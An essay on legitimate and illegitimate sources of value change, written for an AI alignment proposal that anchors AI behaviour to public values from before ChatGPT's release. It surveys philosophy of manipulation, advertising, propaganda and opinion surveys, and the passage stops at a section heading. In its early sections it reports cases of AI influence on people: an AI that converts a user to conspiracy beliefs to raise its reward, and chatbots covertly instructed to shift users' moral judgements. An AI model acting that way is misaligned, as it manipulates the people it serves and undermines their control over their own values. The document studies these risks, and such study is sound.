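# Legitimate and illegitimate sources of value change in public opinion before AI

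## Public values before ChatGPT and the question of how they may change

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act on the goals and values that people intend for them, which requires deciding whose values count and as of when. One proposal is to use a snapshot, meaning a record of public values at a fixed date, as the standard for what an AI should do. The snapshot would capture the public's values just before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

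The date matters because ChatGPT's release gave the general public access to a system that can change minds. If engineers keep updating an AI's standard to match current opinion while the AI influences that opinion, the AI can come to meet its standard by changing what people think. A standard based on public opinion from before that influence began prevents the most direct version of this problem.

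Many people in 2022 had views about what could legitimately change their opinions. A common assumption is that they accepted change through argument, experience and democratic contest, and rejected change through manipulation, advertising and propaganda. This is a plausible empirical claim about a particular public at a particular time, but it is harder to check than it seems.

### Why fix a date at all

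*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the danger with a man called Bob. At each step, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores exposure at minus 100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every further exposure at plus 100. If the AI's task is to maximise the sum of Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step, the best policy over three or more steps is to convert him, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. This is true even if nobody designed the system to manipulate people.

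A small study offers some evidence that chatbots can change people's moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong discussed wrongdoing with a chatbot secretly instructed to push their judgements one way. Their ratings of how immoral the acts were moved in the chosen direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and the shift was still there two weeks later.

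The obvious fix is to score everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this the "initial reward" objective, and it is the closest formal match to a snapshot. It works in Bob's case because the AI leaves him alone. But if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would have the AI pull him back whenever he began to drift away from those beliefs. They call this result reward lock-in.

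The rule also doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, miserable. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible targets and found that each one either risked encouraging influence people would object to or made the AI so cautious that in many settings it could do nothing. Fixing the snapshot to one date stops the target from moving, but it also protects whatever state people were in on that date, good or bad.

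### More than a list of opinions

Two hypothetical people, Miriam and Joe, tell a pollster in November 2022 that the law should not allow assisted dying. Miriam thinks she may be wrong. She would want to hear a good argument for allowing it, and if she ever had to nurse a dying parent, she would give weight to what she learned. Joe holds his view as a matter of faith. He doesn't think a clever argument or a painful experience would be a reason to change it, but he would follow his church if it revised its teaching after long deliberation. Neither would accept being worn down by messages that played on a fear of becoming a burden.

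Miriam and Joe gave the same answer in the poll. Suppose Miriam does nurse her father through his last months and comes to favour a change in the law. An AI that holds her to her 2022 answer respects one thing she valued then but violates another, which is that her view should respond to experience. An AI would make the opposite mistake with Joe if it treated his view as out of date because he had lost an argument, since it would be applying Miriam's standard to him.

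A snapshot of people's values contains openness to revision if those people believed, as part of their values, that their values may or should change under some conditions. Freezing their opinions would then violate one of the values in the snapshot. A faithful snapshot therefore has to record which values may change and how. This holds even if, as one could argue, people's deepest values are the ones they would refuse to see changed, and only lesser preferences should change.

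Before ChatGPT, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, called a preference about how one's preferences form a "preference-change preference". They distinguished it from a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have. In a companion paper, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) give an example of a meta-preference: one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. Someone with that wish might also have a preference-change preference, such as being happy to try a new recipe every week but objecting to being hypnotised.

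Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender system, software that picks videos or songs for a user, could ask permission before showing something likely to change that user's tastes. They also note a weakness in this proposal: the system could first change people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences), and then change their other preferences with full consent. A snapshot of public values from before ChatGPT has the same weakness. If it fixes people's opinions but not their rules for changing them, an AI can change the opinions by influencing the rules. The snapshot therefore has to cover both, and any later change in the rules would also have to happen in ways that people already accepted.

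Franklin and colleagues favour learning and self-chosen development over subliminal influence and induced addiction as mechanisms of change, drawing on philosophers, behavioural scientists and a draft of the European Union's AI Act. This is expert guidance on what people would be wise to want, which may differ from what the public wanted in 2022.

### Six sources of change

The assumption about what people accepted names six sources, and each needs a working definition.

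- Argument means offering reasons that the listener can examine and reject.
- Experience means what a person learns by living through something, such as an illness, a friendship or a war.
- Democratic contest is open rivalry between parties, movements and campaigns for public support, ending in votes or laws that a later majority can reverse.
- Manipulation is influence that works by getting round or misusing a person's judgement. The exact definition is in dispute. Some philosophers require that the influence be hidden, while Ashton and Franklin think a person can know about it and still be its victim.
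- Advertising covers paid messages meant to win a purchase, a vote or support for the payer.
- Propaganda is organised, one-sided communication by a state or other power, meant to shape what a public believes or values.

These labels overlap because they describe different things. "Manipulation" describes how an influence works on the mind, "advertising" describes who pays for it, and "propaganda" describes who organises it and how one-sided it is. A televised campaign spot is both an advertisement and part of a democratic contest, and it may contain a good argument. A health ministry's campaign against smoking fits the definition of propaganda fairly well, though few people would call it that. Someone who objects to an advertisement may therefore be objecting to the payment, a trick in the message or the thing on sale.

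### Values, beliefs and behaviour

Value change here means a lasting change in what a person or public considers good, right or important. Psychologists tend to treat values as broad and comparative. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes them as goals that hold across situations and that a person ranks by importance against other goals. An attitude, by contrast, is about one object, such as a tax or a politician. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) places values at the most abstract of four layers, above momentary wants, practical goals and a person's sense of identity.

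Someone who switches to oat milk after seeing an advertisement has changed what she buys. If she learns that dairy farming produces more emissions than she had thought, she has changed a belief, and if she then backs a candidate who would tax dairy farming, she has changed her vote. Her values have changed only if she comes to give the climate or the animals more weight against other things she cares about, and continues to do so.

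Most research on persuasion measures purchases, beliefs or votes, which are much easier to observe than values. It is risky to infer from these measures that values have changed, since a campaign can shift millions of votes without changing values. It is also risky to infer that values have stayed the same. Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that people often act first and acquire the matching preference afterwards, so a series of small purchases might eventually change a person's values.

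Even studies aimed directly at values tend to meet only part of the definition. Rahman and colleagues gave 200 American adults a standard values questionnaire before and after some of them spent up to ten minutes talking through a dilemma with a chatbot instructed not to recommend anything. Compared with people who read a fixed AI-written text, those who had the conversation moved towards personal over social priorities by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, but the difference had almost vanished by the next task. Teng and colleagues found a shift that lasted at least a fortnight, but they measured people's verdicts on particular misdeeds rather than their values in general.

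### Two ways for an AI to go wrong

The researcher Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* begins with *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), on why human values are malleable. Ammann argues that AI alignment has to avoid two risks. An AI may change people's values illegitimately, or it may block legitimate change. Ammann's proposed test of legitimacy is, roughly, how far the person steers the change. A snapshot of public values from before ChatGPT guards against the first risk, but treating it as a fixed list creates the second.

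The extreme form of the second risk is value lock-in, in which a society's present values become so entrenched that it can no longer correct them. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test bed for this risk by training 18 language models on texts from 1221 to 2022 to represent people of nine successive centuries. They then had other AI systems track the changing values, predict how they would change next, and interact with the simulated people without holding them back. They argue that even an AI that faithfully follows current values tends to reinforce the status quo. However, their scoring gives more credit for closeness to the values of later centuries, which assumes that values have generally improved. The scores are less informative for anyone who doubts this, but the concern about reinforcing the status quo still applies.

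*The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes a feedback loop in which models learn from what people write, people absorb what models write, and the next models learn from those people. In records of ChatGPT use, Qiu, He and colleagues found sudden, sustained drops in the variety of concepts in conversations after new versions came out. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that anyone's values have locked in, since people may also start using a new version for different tasks.

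More recent work asks how much an assistant anchored to the past would slow people down. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person whose values respond to two pulls: one towards whatever values suit current conditions, with strength w, and one towards the assistant's picture of the person, with strength α. The assistant updates that picture at rate λ. When conditions drift at a steady speed, the person's values trail behind them by

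lag = (1/w) × (1 + α/λ) × speed of drift.

Under the paper's default settings (w = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), the person's values lag behind conditions by 40 steps' worth of drift, compared with 20 for someone with no assistant. If the assistant is a literal snapshot that never updates (λ = 0), the same equations imply that the person's values move at only w/(w + α) of the speed of conditions, which is one third with the default w and α, so the gap keeps growing.

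The figures illustrate assumptions and do not measure real people. One assumption that strongly affects the snapshot is that an assistant acting on old values also draws its user towards them. A real system could perhaps act on the values of 2022 without recommending them to anybody, and then α would be small and most of the lag would disappear. How far an assistant can act on values in practice without drawing users towards them is an open question.

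Other recent papers focus on how values change rather than on choosing a date. Kanwal and Tran want alignment to govern how preferences develop, so that people can endorse the process on reflection and manipulation is kept within limits. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about training AI on moral judgements that shift over time. It argues that developers should ideally account for legitimate changes and might want to ignore illegitimate ones, which requires knowing what caused each change. Both approaches still need a standard for which causes are acceptable. One possible source is a snapshot that includes people's preferences about how their preferences change.

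### What a 2022 baseline can and cannot offer

Algorithms were already influencing the public when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Software had for years been ranking the posts and videos that people saw. Two months before ChatGPT's release, Ashton and Franklin pointed out that a recommender can improve its predictions by making its users more predictable, although the demonstrations they cite are simulations. Propaganda, advertising and other older forces had also helped to form the public's values by 2022.

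Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, doubt that an AI-free human baseline still exists. They argue that researchers can keep AI-written text out of an archive but cannot undo AI's influence on the people who write the rest. Their concern is with language models, so their argument is a reason to choose an early baseline date over a later one. But the same reasoning also applies to ranking algorithms, which had already influenced people by 2022. At most, the 2022 date comes before one influence, conversation with a capable AI, reached the general public.

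The other limit is that no survey from before ChatGPT asked a representative sample of the public which causes of change in their values were legitimate and which were not. Pollsters asked about parts of this question, such as targeted political advertising, and experimenters asked people to judge particular kinds of influence. Laws show what legislators were willing to forbid, which is only an indirect guide to what the public found unacceptable. Any answer has to combine evidence of this kind, most of which was gathered for other purposes.

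## Philosophical accounts of legitimate and illegitimate value change

Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Such a test might explain why people accepted argument, experience and democratic contest and rejected manipulation, advertising and propaganda, if they really did, but none produces exactly that division. Some advertising and some propaganda pass every test, and most of the tests cast doubt on at least one source of influence that people supposedly accepted.

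### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) introduces the subject with an example. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. His reasons have failed to persuade her, so he might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his option or play on her fears. People could reasonably call any of these tactics manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common. Most definitions treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

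Hypnosis and subliminal advertising would clearly bypass a person's reason if they worked as well as popular accounts suggest. But if bypassing reason means skipping deliberation altogether, none of Irving's tactics counts, because Tonya is still thinking when she gives in, and almost no advertising or propaganda would count either. Treating every non-rational influence as manipulation, however, is too broad, because it would condemn graphic warnings about smoking, dressing up for a job interview, many appeals to the Golden Rule and a good part of any election campaign. Some philosophers would widen "reason" to include emotions that fit the situation, but they would still have to decide which emotional appeals are fair.

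On the trickery view, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. These criteria classify advertising fairly well. Under them, a notice giving a product's price and size is not manipulative, but the Marlboro man is, because he linked vitality with a product that causes lung cancer.

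Defenders of the trickery view disagree about sincere propagandists. Some think manipulators must be promoting something they themselves regard as faulty, so a propagandist who believes every word manipulates nobody. Others think it matters whether the belief or reason is in fact faulty. On this second view, a sincere propagandist can still manipulate people, but anyone judging whether that happened must first settle what is true or fitting, which is most of what people argue about in a dispute about values.

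Nagging and peer pressure can work without deception. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on medical consent in 1986, described a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient agrees, unconvinced but intimidated. Such pressure lies between persuasion and coercion, and counting it as manipulation covers cases that a definition based on trickery misses. But pressure is a poor test on its own, because a smooth lie exerts none and neither does most advertising. Strikes and boycotts do exert pressure, and they are ordinary tools of democratic politics.

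Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers most everyday cases but doesn't explain why one word applies to both. Noggle has more recently argued that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure makes people act against their own better judgement. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work. Cohen sees no sharp line between manipulation and ordinary tact, such as calming a nervous guest by non-rational means, and doesn't think manipulation is typically bad. If the public used the word that broadly, the claim that people reject manipulation would be false as stated.

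### Hidden influence and careless influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, give a more concrete version of the trickery view. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. An influence is covert if its targets aren't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it if they tried. Coercion is usually wrong and persuasion usually isn't, but both are open, so people can take them into account when they make up their minds, which they can't do with a hidden influence.

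Susser and colleagues apply this to online advertising. A banner with a doctor's contact details on a health website is unlikely to manipulate anyone. The same information becomes manipulative if the doctor is a psychiatrist and the banner appears only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. They divide nudges (changes in how choices are presented that steer people without forbidding any option) in a similar way. A nutrition label helps people think, whereas placing healthy food at eye level plausibly works without their noticing. They also hold that manipulation harms people even when it moves them towards their own goals, although a large enough benefit may justify it.

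The obvious objection is that people can know that someone is manipulating them. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows two cases from other philosophers. In one, Mike doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York, so he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels. In the other, a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. The colleague openly tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and praising drunkenness. She relapses and loses the promotion.

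Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-trippers are usually people who tried to hide their strategy and failed. That might be true of Mike, but it doesn't fit the rival, who never tried to hide anything. Klenk concludes that carelessness defines manipulation. Manipulators choose a method without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to think or act differently. This covers the rival, an advertiser who runs whichever version sells best, and a debater who would use any argument that worked, even if the argument used is sound. In that last case the debater is at fault, but the listener's change of mind may be well founded, so a test for manipulators isn't automatically a test for legitimate value change.

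The idea that manipulation is a kind of carelessness is attractive when software does the influencing. An algorithm might test different notifications and keep the ones that raise sales or win votes for a candidate. It could end up using methods that people would call manipulation if a person had chosen them, even though nobody intended them. Some philosophers drop the requirement of intention, while others say that software manipulates only in a loose sense. Klenk's definition depends on whether the system operates with any concern for users' reasons. Under a related proposal, designers are to blame if they took too little care to prevent manipulative methods.

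### Ammann's test of self-determination

All these definitions require someone who does the influencing, so they treat value change caused by experience as legitimate almost by default. Ammann's test depends on how far people determined the change in their own values and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it, so it applies even when nobody else is involved.

Ammann illustrates the difference between legitimate and illegitimate value change with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel dozes through part of a concert but suspects that he is missing something valuable. He spends several weeks listening and going to more concerts, and eventually comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so the difference must lie in how they acquired it, not in whether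 loving jazz is good. Daniel could have given up at any point, whereas the cult's methods undermined Elsa's ability to direct what happened to her, even if she chose her first meetings freely.

Advertising is closer to Ammann's case of Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system repeatedly suggests videos about it. Finley could have stopped watching but never set out to change, and the company was mainly interested in revenue. Ammann considers the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

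The test is hardest to apply to changes that people neither choose nor control. Miriam, who came to favour assisted dying after nursing her father, didn't choose his illness. Nobody directs their own upbringing either, though it gives them many of the values they later use to judge everything else. Ammann acknowledges that the cases of parenting and education need more work. Joe's case poses a different problem, because he wants his church to direct how his values change. One could reply that he directs the change himself by choosing to defer, but a willing recruit to Elsa's cult could say the same.

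The table below applies each test to the six sources. "Fails" means that the influence counts as illegitimate under that test.

| An influence is illegitimate if it... | Argument | Experience | Democratic contest | Manipulation | Advertising | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skips deliberation altogether | Passes | Passes by default | Passes | Little fails except hypnosis | Nearly all passes | Nearly all passes |
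| uses any non-rational means | Passes | Passes by default | Much fails | Fails | Fails unless purely informative | Mostly fails |
| tricks people | Passes if honest | Passes by default | Misleading campaigns fail | Nagging passes | Honest advertising passes | Sincere propaganda is in dispute |
| puts pressure on people | Passes | Passes by default | Strikes and boycotts fail | Deceit passes | Mostly passes | Fails if threats support it |
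| is hidden | Passes | Passes by default | Covert targeting fails | Open guilt trips pass | Open advertising passes | Passes if source and method are open |
| is careless about reasons | Fails if any argument would have done | Passes by default | Much fails | Fails | Much fails | Much fails |
| escapes the person's control | Passes | Fails if unchosen | Mostly passes | Mostly fails | Unclear | Fails if people can't avoid it |

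None of the tests in the table rules out all advertising or all propaganda. If the public in 2022 rejected both outright, these tests don't explain why. People may have objected to particular methods and been willing to accept honest examples, or they may have objected to something the tests don't measure, such as who pays for a message or how much power the sender has.

### Advertising and created wants

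A well-known objection to advertising is that it helps production create the very wants that production then satisfies. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, the economist Galbraith (1958) argued that the usual case for producing more goods, that people want them, works only if those wants exist independently of production. In Galbraith's view, the central function of modern advertising is to create new wants, and envy of the neighbours creates more.

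Galbraith imagined a man who wakes each morning to find that demons have given him a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. He has every reason to look for these goods, unless he has been cultivating the demons himself, in which case he might do better to cultivate fewer of them. A hungry man, by contrast, doesn't need anyone to tell him that he wants food.

In a 1961 reply, reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025), the economist Friedrich Hayek accepted that other people create most of our wants but denied that this makes them unimportant. He thought that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, and schools deliberately teach children to enjoy literature. If a want counts for little because the thing that satisfies it also created it, then literature and the other arts are worth little. Hayek added that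 opinions, beliefs and much of a person's character also come from the surrounding culture.

Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. Each producer tries to, but its rivals try too, consumers copy each other, and every buyer still chooses between the offers.

Hayek is right that a value isn't illegitimate just because people acquired it from others, since a test that rejected all such values would reject argument and education along with advertising. But this doesn't show that advertisers' methods are as respectable as a teacher's. Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could determine what consumers want. His defence therefore relies on competition among many persuaders, and it is weaker wherever one dominates.

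Later philosophers have argued mostly about advertising's methods and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp think advertising that does more than inform can be manipulative. But Robert Arrington holds that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips argues from a large body of evidence that critics greatly overestimate its power. Weak effects make advertising less dangerous, but they don't settle whether it is legitimate, since people can object to a manipulative method even if it rarely works.

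### Propaganda, honest and otherwise

Bakir, Herring and colleagues (2018), in *Organized Persuasive Communication*, condemn propaganda for persuading people without their free and informed consent. They count organised persuasion as propaganda when it works through deception, incentives or coercion. For example, the leaflets dropped on enemy soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War were coercive because their implicit message was to surrender or die.

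A strength of this account is that it applies to friends and enemies alike. Bakir and colleagues complain that scholars look for propaganda in the past or in undemocratic states, but call similar work in democracies public relations. Edward Bernays, an early practitioner, recalled adopting the name "public relations" because German use in the First World War had made "propaganda" a bad word.

Democratic competition is a problem for the account, however. One of its examples of an incentive is a tax cut that a candidate promises to win over people who would otherwise vote for someone else. If that counts as propaganda, so does much of normal electoral politics.

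A more permissive account defines propaganda neutrally. Bakir and colleagues cite, but reject, one such definition, which treats propaganda as a practical process of persuasion aimed at influencing opinions. Under this definition, propaganda can be honest. A health ministry's campaign against smoking would be an example if its warnings were accurate and carried the ministry's name. But calling a campaign propaganda would then no longer imply anything about its legitimacy, so each campaign would have to be assessed separately.

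According to Bakir and colleagues, early analysts such as Harold Lasswell and Walter Lippmann sometimes saw organised manipulation of the masses as an unfortunate necessity in a democracy. This view would excuse even dishonest propaganda, and in practice the persuaders would usually decide when manipulation was necessary.

Many philosophers allow some exception of this kind. If an interrogator can find a hidden bomb only by manipulating the terrorist who planted it, the manipulation seems justified. But a justified deception isn't necessarily an acceptable way to form values. Suppose a government is justified in lying to its citizens to keep up support for a war. It would still be odd to treat the hatred the lie produces as the citizens' own considered view. The justification for the lie therefore doesn't settle whether the resulting change should count as a revision of public values in a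 snapshot of them.

### Experience that gives no reasons

L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience concerns changes that come from experience rather than argument. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul's two definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it. It is personally transformative if it substantially changes her point of view, and with it her core preferences or her experience of being herself. Falling in love for the first time can be both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, add that people can't fully anticipate such changes, which limits informed planning by both individuals and groups.

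Miriam's months with her father could be an experience of this kind. She didn't know what nursing him would be like or what she would care about afterwards, so she could hardly have weighed up the change in advance. Even so, her new view seems better founded than one picked up from a slogan.

Learning explains only part of Miriam's change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates changes that come from learning or reasoning from those that come from drift, volition or transformation. After a change of the second kind, a person's preferences are no more informed or rational than before. Miriam now knows what a slow death looks like from the bedside. That knowledge doesn't determine how much weight she should give to ending suffering compared with protecting vulnerable patients, and another daughter might go through the same months and come out more opposed to assisted dying.

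It may also matter that nobody designed the experience to change her mind. If a campaign group had paid for her to spend a week on a ward it had chosen, her new view would look more suspect. Yet experiences that nobody designed can also do damage. A soldier may come home from a war with real knowledge of what war is like and a lasting contempt for civilians. Anyone who accepts experience as a legitimate source of value change must therefore either accept the soldier's change too or add a condition that excludes it.

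### True arguments that mislead

Arguments can also be hard to classify as legitimate or illegitimate. Suppose a campaigner sends Miriam ten true stories about patients who felt pushed into an assisted death but leaves out the evidence on how common such cases are. Each story gives her a reason she can examine, and nothing bypasses her deliberation or puts pressure on her. The trickery view can still explain what is wrong, because the selection draws more of her attention to these cases than their importance warrants. The hidden-influence view can too, if she couldn't easily find out what the campaigner had omitted.

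Nobody can present everything, or present it all at once. A surgeon describing an operation has to say first either that 90% of patients survive or that 10% die, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. Some defenders of nudges argue that if framing is unavoidable, choosing a frame deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees, using the analogy of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

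A stricter rule would require speakers to disclose the important considerations against their own view. That is reasonable to ask of a surgeon, but it would rule out most election speeches and any defence lawyer's closing argument. People tolerate one-sided argument in courts and elections partly because an opponent will supply what is missing. Whether a selective argument is legitimate then depends on the whole exchange as well as the message, much as Hayek's defence of advertising depended on rival producers. The same ten stories are therefore harder to defend when the other side has no money to reply.

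### Judging by the earlier self or the later self

Whichever test applies, someone has to judge the result. The person whose values changed is the obvious judge, but their verdict may depend on whether they use their old values or their new ones. Miriam's earlier self would favor her old values, so a change she would now defend looks like a loss. If the later self decides, successful indoctrination passes, because it leaves people pleased with what they have become. Elsa is glad that she loves jazz, but Bob is also glad to be a conspiracy theorist after an AI has made him one, so their approval doesn't distinguish the two cases.

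Policymakers face the same problem when they try to make people better off in those people's own judgment. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) examines this standard for nudges. The standard is clearest when people had definite preferences before the nudge or wanted help with self-control. It becomes ambiguous when the nudge shapes what they later prefer, since they might be content with the results of either of two opposite nudges. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) finds the same ambiguity in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy whichever way they choose.

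One proposed solution is to ask what the earlier self would have wanted with better information. This works well for mistaken beliefs but only partly handles Miriam's change, because what she weighs most heavily also shifted, and more facts wouldn't necessarily have caused that shift.

Another approach is to ask which outcome is better for the person, without relying on either self's view. Paul and Sunstein think standards of welfare might settle some cases, but they see a serious difficulty in comparing goods that have no common measure. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers still disagree about what welfare means for someone whose self changes. A snapshot of public opinion would face a further problem, because the theory of welfare would come from outside it and might not be one the public held.

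Paul's own answer, quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, gives weight to revelation, the discovery of what it is like to live with one's choices and the preferences that follow from them. Revelation has value even if the choice brings hardship, which explains why someone might choose a transformative experience without knowing how it will turn out. It does less to separate good changes from bad ones, because someone who joins a cult also discovers what that life is like.

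Susser and colleagues require that people be able, in principle, to reflect critically on their motives and endorse them as their own. A stronger version would require that they still endorse a change once they know exactly what caused it. Many victims of hidden influence would then withdraw their approval, but a thoroughly indoctrinated person might not. Elsa, too, could learn all about the drugs and be grateful for them.

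Ammann proposes judging the process of value change without relying on the person's old or new values. This avoids asking whether jazz is worth loving, but people's views about good processes can also change. A cult can teach its members that giving up control is the highest form of freedom, and they will then approve of the process that indoctrinated them. The same regress then arises over whether to judge that process by their old or new views about how values should change.

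A snapshot that includes people's rules for changing their minds can stop the regress, because their earlier rules then determine how their values may change without determining what those values become. However, this fixes bad rules in place along with good ones. If Joe's church became corrupt, a system that followed his 2022 rule would still treat the church's new teaching as a legitimate reason for him to change his values, and would give no weight to the argument that exposed the corruption.

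## Surveys of which influences people accepted before ChatGPT

Between 2015 and August 2022, researchers asked people in Europe, North America and Australia whether beliefs should respond to evidence, whether a government may use hidden messages, whether campaigns may use personal data, and whether particular political ads were acceptable. The answers only partly support the common assumption. Most people favoured openness to evidence, and hidden influence was less popular than open influence. But large minorities accepted hidden influence for a good cause, and British viewers found most real political ads acceptable even though majorities in earlier polls had objected to targeted political advertising.

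### Openness to evidence

Miriam would want to hear a good argument against her view on assisted dying, while Joe holds his as a matter of faith. In *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) developed a scale that helps to show how many Americans resemble each of them. People rate eight statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and their answers give a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more openness to evidence. One statement is "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." Agreeing with another, which says that certain beliefs are "just too important to abandon" however good the case against them, lowers the score.

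In February 2016, 375 Americans took the test through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Their mean score was 69.8, and only 19.2% scored at or below the midpoint, which suggests that most Americans were more like Miriam than Joe.

The result depends heavily on who answers and how the statements are worded. In April 2019, Pennycook and colleagues surveyed a new sample that matched the American population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. People who saw the original statements averaged 56.7, and 43% were at or below the midpoint. Others saw a version that replaced "beliefs" with "opinions" and reworded one other statement. They averaged 65.5, and 20.4% were at or below the midpoint.

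One explanation is that some people take "beliefs" to mean religious beliefs. Consistent with this, the correlation between openness and religious belief weakened from −0.42 to −0.20 when the wording changed. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and zero means no relationship.) Or people may find opinions easier to give up because they sound more like matters of taste. Either way, the figure showing less openness may be the better guide for a snapshot of values, since many of the values people care about most are closer to religious convictions than to casual opinions.

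Moral traditionalists were less open. In the 2016 sample, openness correlated at −0.54 with the importance people gave to tradition, loyalty, authority and purity, and at −0.46 with social conservatism. The link with traditional values was much weaker (−0.17) in the 2019 group that answered about "opinions". Differences between the parties were small. In a third survey, of 778 Americans in May 2019, Democrats averaged 65.1 on the "opinions" version, independents 64.9 and Republicans 61.2.

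The average supporter of either party therefore leaned towards openness, but a sizeable minority of Americans did not. An AI that applied the majority's rule to everyone would treat Joe as if he were Miriam. The scale also covers only evidence and argument, not whether a person's values should change after nursing a parent or losing an election. And people who agree that evidence should be considered may not consider it themselves.

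### Hidden messages for a good cause

Reisch and Sunstein (2016) come closer to testing whether people object to a method of influence in *Do Europeans like nudges?* In September 2015, they asked about 1,000 people in each of five European countries and about 2,000 in the United Kingdom whether they approved of 15 hypothetical policies, most of them nudges.

Two of the policies would make cinemas show messages against smoking and overeating, one through ordinary public education and the other through subliminal advertising. The question explained that subliminal advertisements go by too quickly for people to be consciously aware of them. For comparison, a third policy would have the government assume on tax returns that people want to give €50 to the Red Cross or another good cause unless they opt out.

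| Country | Approve of open messages | Approve of subliminal messages | Gap in points | Approve of automatic donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 77% | 54% | 23 | 48% |
| United Kingdom | 67% | 49% | 18 | 25% |
| France | 66% | 40% | 26 | 29% |
| Germany | 63% | 42% | 21 | 23% |
| Hungary | 40% | 37% | 3 | 37% |
| Denmark | 35% | 25% | 10 | 14% |

Subliminal messages were less popular than open ones in every country, by an average of about 17 points. The difference was similar in a United States survey, where 53% approved of the open messages and 41% of the subliminal ones. Because the place, the purpose and the authority behind the messages were the same, the gap suggests that many people objected to the hidden method itself. The comparison is imperfect because the questions called the open messages "public education messages" and the subliminal ones "advertisements", a word that may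 have put some people off.

More surprisingly, a quarter of Danes, nearly half of Britons and a majority of Italians accepted the hidden method. Reisch and Sunstein think this is because people judge a nudge mainly by its goal, and most people want less smoking and overeating.

The survey's format probably raised approval as well. Respondents judged each policy separately, so nobody had to explain why a government would need hidden messages when it could use open ones. Reisch and Sunstein think it likely that some people who approve of a policy in isolation would reject it if they saw the alternatives. The approval rates of 25% to 54% are therefore better evidence that people are lenient about methods when the cause is good than that they had thought about subliminal influence and endorsed it.

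Trust in the sender may matter too. In Hungary and Denmark most people rejected even the open messages, so support could drop less when the method was hidden. Reisch and Sunstein attribute the Hungarian results to widespread distrust of government. They find Denmark harder to explain because Danes have traditionally trusted their government, although trust in politicians there fell from 54% in 2007 to 37% in 2015.

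The automatic donation was less popular than subliminal messages in five countries and equally unpopular in Hungary. If people judged influences by whether they were hidden, they would have preferred the donation, because a taxpayer can see it on the form and cancel it, whereas a cinema audience can't see a subliminal message. Reisch and Sunstein conclude that people don't want a government to take their money without clear consent, even for a good cause. Many respondents apparently minded losing €50 through inattention more than an influence they would never notice.

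People were also willing to let a government persuade them openly and emotionally. Between 76% and 88% in each country approved of a national campaign with vivid and sometimes graphic stories and images to stop people using their phones while driving. Such a campaign is propaganda under a broad definition, so if the European public rejected propaganda, it had a narrower idea in mind, probably one that involves lies or a bad cause.

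### Personal data and political messages

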